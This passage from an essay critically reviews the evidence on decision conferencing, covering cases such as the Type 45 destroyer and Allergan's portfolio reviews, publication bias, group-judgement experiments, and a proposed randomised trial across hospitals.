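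The decision conferences on the Royal Navy's Type 45 destroyer have a longer record. Phillips ran them with the people responsible for the ship, who traded off time, cost and performance and agreed on how to proceed within 15 months. He credits the process with saving the contractor two years of design work.

In 2004 the Ministry of Defence said that it needed only eight ships, and two years later it decided to build six, according to Lombardi and Rudd in *The Type 45 Daring-Class Destroyer*. The ships began entering service in July 2010. Voyce and Wixey write in *Type 45* that the class has a reputation for world-class air defence and for fragile power and propulsion.

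One of the conferences was about propulsion, but the evidence doesn't justify blaming it for the ships' early difficulties, which Voyce and Wixey attribute to a combination of circumstances. By the same reasoning, the conferences can't be credited with the air defence. They did produce agreement quickly, but the ship's later history shows that quick agreement reveals little about how well the thing agreed on will perform.

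### One meeting or eight years

Phillips uses two case studies in his 2007 chapter, one of a single conference and one of a sustained engagement that he believes can lead to "committed alignment". A long engagement also lets researchers see what the client did between meetings.

The best documented example is Allergan, an American drug company that Phillips advised for eight years. Its managers did not trust their sales forecasts. They also worried that choosing projects by financial value alone would favour safe, short-term work at the expense of innovation. Every September, senior managers spent two days reviewing all the company's research projects in EQUITY. By 2003 they were judging projects on five criteria:

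- financial value
- unmet medical need
- protection of the existing business
- contribution to the company's future direction
- probability of success

Phillips and Bana e Costa plotted the projects Allergan was actually funding against the efficient frontier, year by year from 1998. Such repeated checks on where the money went are rare in this field. The funded portfolio moved closer to the frontier over time, and they take this as evidence that the company was getting better value.

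Part of the movement may come from a change in the model. In 2000 the managers added the criterion about the company's future, and Phillips and Bana e Costa note that this narrowed the area of possible portfolios. If the best portfolio for a given budget scores 100 and a poor one scores 40, new criteria that raise the poor one to 80 bring a company funding it much closer to the frontier, even though it has moved no money. Separating this effect from that of moving money would require scoring every year's portfolios on the same criteria.

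Individual projects give more direct evidence, and it is mixed. The September 2004 review picked out an expensive project that Allergan had licensed from another company about three years earlier. Its benefits looked increasingly marginal, and Allergan cancelled it about a month after the review. The company might have cancelled it anyway, because the research results were already discouraging, but the review made managers compare the project with everything else they could do with the money.

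Another project, an eye treatment labelled O, fell outside the affordable part of the frontier two years running but was still under way. EQUITY showed that keeping it within the budget would mean giving up two other projects. Although Allergan had used the method for years, its managers still treated the ranking as advice, which is how Phillips thinks a model should be used.

A series of conferences has several advantages over a single meeting. Members of Allergan's executive committee took part in the reviews, so the people who made the final decisions already knew the reasons for the recommendations. Phillips and Bana e Costa report little controversy when the committee met. New evidence could change a project's score the following September. A regular review gives some protection against escalation of commitment, because managers have to defend a failing project again each year. The Newham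 committee had begun with one hurried day, but it planned something similar when it promised to reconsider SHiNE in the next budget.

Phillips and Bana e Costa think a group may need two or three years to build enough trust for its members to usefully look at how far their current spending falls short of the frontier. They suggest that until then it may be wiser to show only the order of priorities, since people protecting their departments may take the comparison as an attack. They also recommend that, even after a single conference, senior staff take at least two weeks to think about unexpected results before deciding.

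Clients who stay for eight years are not typical, however. A company that found its first review useless would not have paid for seven more, so comparing long engagements with single meetings partly means comparing satisfied clients with everyone else. Allergan also supported the paper that describes its experience. Eight annual reviews take at least 16 days of senior managers' time, which they could have spent examining their projects in some other way.

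Long engagements can also depend heavily on a few people. Allergan's reviews had a central team with its own leader and the backing of the head of research. Phillips and Bana e Costa warn that a model will not outlast its champions unless the organisation makes the process part of its normal work. Wood similarly considers managers' actions after the meeting crucial to implementation.

### Which cases reach print

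Most evidence about implementation comes from cases that facilitators chose to write about. They have little to gain from describing a conference that produced no action, and a client who has abandoned a plan is unlikely to want that reported in a journal. The facilitator may not even know about the failure, because disappointed clients often just stop getting in touch.

Even if every published account is accurate, selective publication can make the method look more successful than it is. Suppose that 50 of 100 conferences lead to action, the same proportion Nutt found for ordinary decisions. If facilitators write up one in five of the successes and one in 25 of the failures, readers will see ten successes and two failures, a success rate of 83 per cent instead of 50 per cent.

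Consultants rarely publish, as Wood noted, and when they do, they can choose their cases. Phillips and Bana e Costa draw on work with more than 70 organisations but describe only Allergan's case in detail. Their other main case is a composite of several real projects, which they call "hypothetical but realistic". It is a helpful guide to planning a long engagement, with its preparatory meetings, team workshops and final session to merge the results, but it cannot show whether a client implemented the recommendations.

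Many clients are also anonymous, so outsiders cannot check what happened afterwards, for example to the sales of an unnamed shampoo. When the client is named, other people can add to the account, as they have with the destroyer, and what they add is often less flattering than the original.

Two kinds of publication partly escape the problem. A survey of many conferences from one centre, like the one at Albany, can show that participants thought some meetings a waste of time, if the researchers report those meetings too. Academics interested in how groups use models can also find a disappointing case worth reporting. Rouwette and Franco devote two chapters to Newham, where the model changed the discussion but the committee didn't follow it. Consultants could do more by listing the agreed actions at the end of every conference and checking after one year and three years whether they were carried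 out, whatever they expected to find.

### How far to trust advocates' claims

British universities publish impact case studies to show that their research has had effects outside academia. LSE's *Revolutionising decision-making in complex multi-stakeholder environments* (2015) is one such study, on decision conferencing. It names clients and gives some details that outsiders can check, which makes it more useful than most promotional writing, but it mixes these details with much broader claims.

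LSE states, without naming the study, that organisations using decision conferencing were found to make group decisions more efficiently and with more participation. It also says that they identified the options with the best value for money and so used scarce resources more efficiently. But identifying those options doesn't ensure that an organisation will fund them. The Newham committee identified a cheaper portfolio and chose to fund something else.

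In 2009 Phillips worked with one of NATO's strategic commands on a €540 million budget that had to satisfy 26 countries. The projects ranged from conceptual studies to equipment for dealing with roadside bombs in Afghanistan. Admiral Richard Leaman praised the method for its ability to "take the politics out of the debate" and for producing a coherent five-year programme of work.

The admiral's praise is good evidence that a senior client was pleased and that the group produced a plan. It does not show how much of the programme NATO carried out over the five years, or how well the projects worked. Leaman's remark about politics is also a doubtful description of the method. Twenty-six governments can reasonably disagree about how much a bomb detector matters compared with a long-term study, and a model makes such disagreements easier to discuss but does not make them matters of fact.

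The LSE had its own interests. It owned Hiview and EQUITY, which Catalyze marketed. The 2015 statement lists the European Medicines Agency and Britain's National Audit Office both as supporters of the research and as organisations that the LSE team had helped. This is a reason to prefer the claims that someone else can confirm, though it doesn't make the statement false.

People downloaded the government's manual on multi-criteria analysis 1,890 times from the LSE's website in June 2012, which shows interest in the subject but little more. The claim about the European Medicines Agency is stronger. According to LSE, the agency used decision conferencing to develop a new scheme for assessing drugs, then revised the guidance template that assessors use across Europe. That revision is complete and publicly documented, so anyone can compare the old template with the new one. It is harder to establish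 whether assessors now make better decisions about medicines.

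## Whether the decisions themselves are better

A decision can be judged by its process, the accuracy of the judgements behind it or its result. Suppose a medicines agency holds a decision conference on whether to approve a new drug. In a good process, the assessors read all the trials, consider the alternatives and hear out the doubters. If they estimate the risk of liver damage at 1 in 1,000, that judgement is accurate if about 1 patient in 1,000 suffers it. The result is good if patients end up healthier than they would have been without the drug.

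Doing well on one of these doesn't guarantee doing well on the others. Careful assessors will misjudge a drug's risk if the trials left out the most vulnerable patients. Assessors who correctly give a drug a 70 per cent chance of helping should expect it not to help three times in ten. Rouwette and Franco add that even an unbiased decision can fail because of what other people do. A careless agency can also get a good outcome by luck.

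### Satisfied groups can decide badly

Chun describes how the aims of research on group decision support changed during the 1980s. The early experiments gave students problems with correct answers, so researchers could score the decisions. Once the systems reached real organisations, where nobody knew the correct answers, researchers paid more attention to whether users were satisfied and agreed with each other.

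But several studies in Chun's review found that satisfaction does not always rise with decision quality. In 1961 Hoffman and Maier reported that a group's acceptance of a solution often had little to do with how good it was. In Gallupe's experiments, computer support improved decisions but increased conflict and reduced satisfaction. Zigurs and colleagues found that it made people feel better about the process without improving their decisions, which Chun calls an "illusory benefit". In 1974 Johnson gave 49 businessmen ten situations. They could identify the ideal decision in each, but overwhelmingly chose a worse one that avoided conflict.

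Satisfaction is a poor guide to the process too, because participants can't tell that an option was overlooked if nobody mentioned it. Confidence doesn't establish accuracy either. Rouwette and Franco cite research in which doctors who were completely certain of their diagnoses were wrong 40 per cent of the time. People also usually rate a meeting long before anyone knows the result of the decision.

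### Can a group beat its best member?

Accuracy is easiest to study when the researcher already knows the answer. In *False Wisdom of Crowds(?)* (2012), a speaker asked an audience to estimate the population of Albany, New York. People formed 11 groups of three, wrote down their own estimates, and then talked and agreed on a group estimate. Only one group's estimate was closer to the census figure than each of its members' own estimates. In six groups, one member was more accurate than the group, and in the other four, two members were.

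Nobody knew beforehand which member would be closest, which makes this result less discouraging. The group estimates were closer than 19 of the 33 individual ones, so a group was slightly more likely than not to beat a member picked at random.

The type of task also affects how well groups do. *Group deliberation* distinguishes problems where someone can demonstrate the right answer from judgements where no one can. When the answer can be demonstrated, as in a puzzle, one member who sees it can convince the rest. *Effort and Performance* mentions research in which groups outperformed even their most capable members, but also studies of mutual funds in which teams did no better than individual managers and sometimes did worse. Most questions discussed in a decision conference are closer to managing a fund than to solving a puzzle.

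### Reagan-Cirincione's experiment

Reagan-Cirincione (1994), in *Improving the Accuracy of Group Judgment*, tested whether small groups, given enough help, could beat their best members at judgement tasks with known answers. The help combined a facilitator, the social judgement analysis that Rohrbaugh's group used at Albany, and a computer to calculate and display the results.

In an invented example of this kind of task, members estimate the prices of 25 houses from their size, age and distance from a station. Each person has to decide how much weight to give each predictor and what shape its relationship with price takes. For example, the price might fall quickly over the first mile from the station and then level off.

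A blog post with the same title, *Improving the Accuracy of Group Judgment* (2013), reproduces the treatment's 11 steps. In outline, they went as follows:

- Working alone, each member stated weights and relationships, then judged 25 cases as wholes.
- The computer inferred from those judgements the weights the person had actually used. The member compared these with the stated weights and reconciled the two.
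- The group looked at everyone's reconciled weights and discussed them with the facilitator.
- The group agreed on weights and judged 25 cases together. After each judgement, it saw what its past judgements or stated weights would have predicted.
- After another display and discussion, the group set its weights again and judged 25 cases, this time seeing the prediction before each judgement.
- A last display and discussion led to an agreed rule for making such judgements.

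The groups performed "significantly better than their most proficient members", who are a hard standard to beat. None of the 11 steps gave the groups the right answers, so the treatment did not work simply by correcting people's mistakes for them.

A formula from research on social judgement suggests where the improvement may have come from. Accuracy here is the correlation between someone's judgements and the right answers. Leaving out a term that is usually small, it is

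accuracy = match × consistency × predictability

Match is how closely the judge's weights follow those that determine the answer. Consistency is how steadily the judge applies them from one case to the next. Predictability is how far the predictors determine the answer. Suppose, with invented figures, that the best member has a match of 0.95 and a consistency of 0.80, and the task has a predictability of 0.90. Multiplying the three gives this person an accuracy of 0.68. A group with slightly worse weights, giving a match of 0.90, could still reach 0.79 if it applied its agreed rule with a consistency of 0.98.

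If the improvement came mainly from consistency, a computer could achieve much of it by applying one good judge's weights to every case. A researcher could find out what the discussion added by having a computer apply both the group's final rule and the best member's own rule, then comparing the results.

Reagan-Cirincione tested the facilitation, judgement analysis and computing as one package, so her result does not show how much each part contributed. The package also differed from an ordinary decision conference, where people don't usually start by judging 25 cases alone. Her groups did not have to invent options or decide which aims they cared about, and nobody had a department to protect. The experiment is good evidence that a group can combine its members' factual judgements well with this kind of help. It is much weaker evidence that a company will choose a better strategy, which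 can't be checked against a known correct answer.

### Structure or computing

Chun explains how experiments can separate the effect of a structured procedure from the effect of the computer. Some groups get no support, others follow the procedure by hand, and others follow it with a computer. Comparing the first two shows the effect of structure, and comparing the last two shows what the computer adds.

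In Chun's review, six studies found that groups with computer support made better decisions than groups with no support, one found no difference and one found that they made worse decisions. When the comparison groups followed a structured procedure by hand, two studies found better decisions with computer support and seven found no difference. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from the structure. But counting studies ignores their size, and most of these studies tested students on set problems, often in a single session.

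The result also doesn't mean that a decision conference could do without its model, because a group can use the model without a computer. It can score options and multiply by weights on a flip chart, although trying out other weights would take much longer.

Huff (1992), in *The Efficacy of Group Decision Support Systems*, made the comparison in the US Air Force. Seven groups of five middle managers, military and civilian, spent two days on real choices about environmental training for different career fields. Some groups had a facilitator and a computer system, some had a facilitator and worked by hand, and some had neither. The groups with neither decided fastest and agreed most. Those with only a facilitator were slower and agreed less, and those with both were slowest and agreed least.

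Some groups worked under two of these conditions. Their members found the tasks harder with the computer than with a facilitator alone. They also found working with a facilitator harder than working unaided, and thought it led to more conflict. Huff concludes that small groups with fairly simple choices may not benefit from a group decision support system.

Huff's results are a useful warning about speed and agreement, but neither measures the quality of a decision. A facilitator who makes people examine more evidence will slow them down and may expose real disagreements. The supported groups could therefore have made better choices or worse ones. With only seven groups, a few argumentative people could also have had a large effect on the results.

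### What groups under threat produced

Chun also claims in the thesis that decision conferences improved "decision quality", based on participants' ratings of the numbers of alternatives and criteria. For eight conferences that Phillips ran with EQUITY, Chun could compare these ratings with the actual numbers in the models. He classed five of the groups as under high threat because their documents expressed strong dissatisfaction or a sense that something was badly wrong. The other three were pursuing opportunities from a secure position.

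| | High threat | Low threat |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria in the model | 2.8 | 4.7 |
| Options per area | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| Areas | 9.2 | 8.0 |
| Rating for number of alternatives (out of 7) | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| Rating for number of criteria (out of 7) | 5.8 | 5.9 |

(The ratings come from 60 people at all 11 of Phillips's conferences in the survey, including those that did not use EQUITY.)

The threatened groups used fewer criteria and considered fewer options in each area, yet their members were almost as pleased with the help they received. Chun suggests that each group compared the conference with its own usual meetings. Managers in a crisis might normally consider two options, so four would seem a clear improvement. Managers in a comfortable position might normally consider three and be equally impressed by five.

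A less favourable reading is that people could not judge the number of options and gave high ratings because they liked the meeting. Nobody had counted the options in a conventional meeting, so the data fit both readings. Counting them in conventional meetings of threatened and unthreatened groups would help decide between the two.

The difference in the models is also less certain than the averages suggest. Threatened groups had more areas, so they considered nearly as many options in total, about 36 against 39 for the others. Two of the threatened groups used four criteria, while one of the unthreatened groups, which was discussing how to market decision conferencing, used only two. Dividing the eight conferences at random into sets of five and three would give the set of three at least as large a lead in criteria one time in eight. Chun classified the threat himself and acknowledges that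 this could have introduced bias.

Even a correct count of a group's criteria would be only a rough guide to the quality of its decision process. A list of seven can include two that measure the same thing, and a group that lists only two may have found the ones that matter.

### Why field trials are rare

It is hard to test directly whether decision conferences lead to better decisions. The test would need two identical teams facing the same decision, with only one holding a conference, and Rouwette and Franco explain that a researcher is unlikely to find such teams. A client could split one team in half, but few would agree to that when they need everyone's knowledge and support.

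Comparing whatever meetings happen to take place is easier, but Finlay complained that nobody can then separate the effects of the facilitator, the method and the situation.

Rouwette and Franco compare the field with medicine, where personal experience ranks lowest as evidence, case studies rank higher, and randomised controlled trials rank near the top. Most evidence on methods like decision conferencing comes from case studies.

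### The dispute over experiments

Colin Eden objects that controlled experiments remove the complexity these methods are meant to handle. The participants may be strangers who will never work together again, and the experimenter replaces the client. Eden's *On evaluating the performance of wide-band Group Decision Support Systems* (1995), which concerns systems that help organisations with complex strategic issues, argues that evaluators have to consider a group's past and future, the negotiation between its members and the consultant's relationship with the client. Eden wants more action research, in which researchers study a real problem while helping to solve it, but he does not ask for less of other kinds.

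Replying in *On evaluating the performance of GSS* (1998), Finlay agrees that strategic systems may need different measures of success from systems that mainly help people exchange ideas. But he does not accept that a sound theory of why a method should work can make up for a lack of experimental evidence. He proposes pursuing theory and evidence together, on the model of the PIMS programme, which pooled data on the strategies and performance of many businesses.

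People also disagree about what counts as success. *Horses for courses* (1996), by Eden and Fran Ackermann, considers the criteria that developers, facilitators, clients, vendors and academics might use. For example, a client might be happy with a quick settlement from which an academic learns nothing about the method.

Rouwette and Franco accept that experiments on real teams are difficult but still want systematic evaluation. They suggest that evaluators either use a common framework that links features of a meeting to its claimed products, with questionnaires before and after, or use a theory to explain why people changed. Rouwette and colleagues took the second approach in seven group model-building projects, using Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour, and found changes in attitudes, subjective norms and intentions.

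Both approaches improve on a facilitator's recollections, but neither shows that a decision was good, because a group can become more favourable to a bad plan. Rouwette and Franco cautiously conclude that the methods in their book are evidence-based, but they are referring to communication, understanding and consensus. Their list of claimed products includes new knowledge and commitment, but not accurate forecasts or better results.

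Eden's objection is much weaker against a field experiment like Huff's, in which people worked on a real task for their own organisation. Researchers can also leave the problem and the team as they are and control only how the meeting runs.

### Controlled studies of related methods

The closest controlled work concerns group model building. In *Is Group Model Building worthwhile?*, McCardle-Keurentjes, Rouwette and colleagues argue that differences in context may have biased the many field studies that report success. Their experiment compared 13 groups that used the method with 13 that did not. The comparison included participants' perceptions, so even controlled research may rely partly on opinion.

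McCardle‐Keurentjes, Rouwette and colleagues (2018), in *Potential benefits of model use in group model building*, tested decision aids, including cause-and-effect diagrams, with a hidden profile task. Each member receives only some of the information, and the best option becomes clear only when members pool it. The task suits the question well because groups often fail to use what their members know, and the experimenter can tell whether they chose correctly.

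Rouwette, who took part in this research, and Franco report that the favourable field results have been difficult to reproduce in controlled settings. Eden could reply that the laboratory removed what makes the method work. But the field results may also have been due in large part to willing clients, gifted facilitators or questionnaires biased towards favourable answers.

Decision conferencing itself has been studied less. Rouwette and Franco found only 12 evaluations of related methods from 2000 to 2020 that checked whether the methods produced what was claimed for them. Eleven were about group model building, and one was Schilling's work on alignment. As of 2026, no published trial seems to have randomly assigned real organisations to decision conferences with or without a model.

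Researchers in other fields have managed to measure accuracy and results in realistic conditions. In *An examination of group process in judgmental forecasting*, established work groups made four real sales forecasts, using four methods of reaching a group judgement. All four methods were more accurate than the average of the members' separate forecasts. The largest improvements came from the first round of a Delphi survey and from choosing the member whom the group thought most accurate, so a long discussion was not essential. The link between confidence and accuracy varied with the method, which is another reason not to use confidence as a substitute for measured accuracy.

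A single probability forecast is hard to score, but a researcher with hundreds of forecasts can check whether events given a 30 per cent chance happen about 30 per cent of the time. In a tournament on world events, Mellers and colleagues (2014) found that training in probability, working in teams and grouping the best forecasters together all improved accuracy. They assigned people at random to the training and to the teams, so they could separate those two effects. The benefit of grouping the best forecasters is harder to isolate, because the researchers chose them for their accuracy in the first year.

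Business games let researchers judge decisions by their simulated results. In *Decision Support System Effectiveness*, teams of three students from two classes ran simulated companies for eight weeks, and only one class had a computerised support system. According to Chun's review, the supported teams did no better than the others at first but did better later. The two classes may have differed in other ways, but the delay suggests that a single-meeting trial could miss benefits that come with practice.

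### A trial that could separate the effects

A large organisation with many similar units could run a useful trial. Suppose that 60 hospitals each have to divide a budget for buildings and equipment, and that all of them have applied for help. They are not identical, but a lottery would spread their differences fairly evenly. It would assign 20 hospitals to each of three kinds of meeting:

| Meeting | Who runs it | Model |
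|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | The hospital's own chair | None |
| Facilitated | An outside facilitator | None |
| Decision conference | An outside facilitator | The group builds one |

All the meetings in the study would last two days and involve people in similar jobs. Comparing meetings that have no outside facilitator with facilitated meetings that use no model would show what the facilitator adds. Comparing facilitated meetings with and without a model would show what the model adds. Each facilitator would run equal numbers of meetings with and without a model, so that a gifted facilitator could not make one method look better. Observers would need to check that facilitators who believe in modelling also do their best without it.

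To measure the process, researchers could ask each participant before the meeting to list privately the options and facts they think important, then count how many came up in the discussion. This would work like a hidden profile built from real knowledge. Readers who do not know which kind of meeting a hospital held could also rate its written reasons for the decision.

The researchers could measure accuracy by asking each group to forecast 20 things that will become known within a year, such as patient numbers or whether building work already under way will finish on time. Forecasts about newly proposed projects would be less useful, because nobody finds out how a rejected project would have gone. The researchers could score each forecast by squaring the gap between the probability the group gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.8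 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

Auditors could check after one and three years what each hospital had done and whether patients had benefited. Measuring commitment before and after the meeting, as Wood recommends, would show whether committed groups also judged well.

With 20 groups of each kind, the trial would reliably detect only a large effect, one that made the average decision conference better than about four in five facilitated meetings without a model. Comparing how the decisions turned out would require far more cases. If a method raised the proportion of successful decisions from 50 to 60 per cent, researchers would need about 390 decisions made with it and as many made without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Pooling several trials, much as Finlay proposed, would be the realistic way to reach such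 numbers.

At 12 people per meeting, the trial would take 1,440 days of participants' time, though the hospitals would have spent some of that time on their budgets anyway. It would keep the real problems, colleagues and consequences that Eden wants to preserve, but it would test a long engagement like Allergan's only if the hospitals repeated the meetings for several years.

The forecasts also could not show whether a hospital was right to value shorter waiting times above quieter wards. Researchers could ask participants to set the weights again a year later, without showing them the old ones. If the new weights were very different, and no change in circumstances explained why, this would suggest that the group had divided its budget according to preferences that did not last. Similar weights would not prove that the original ones were right.
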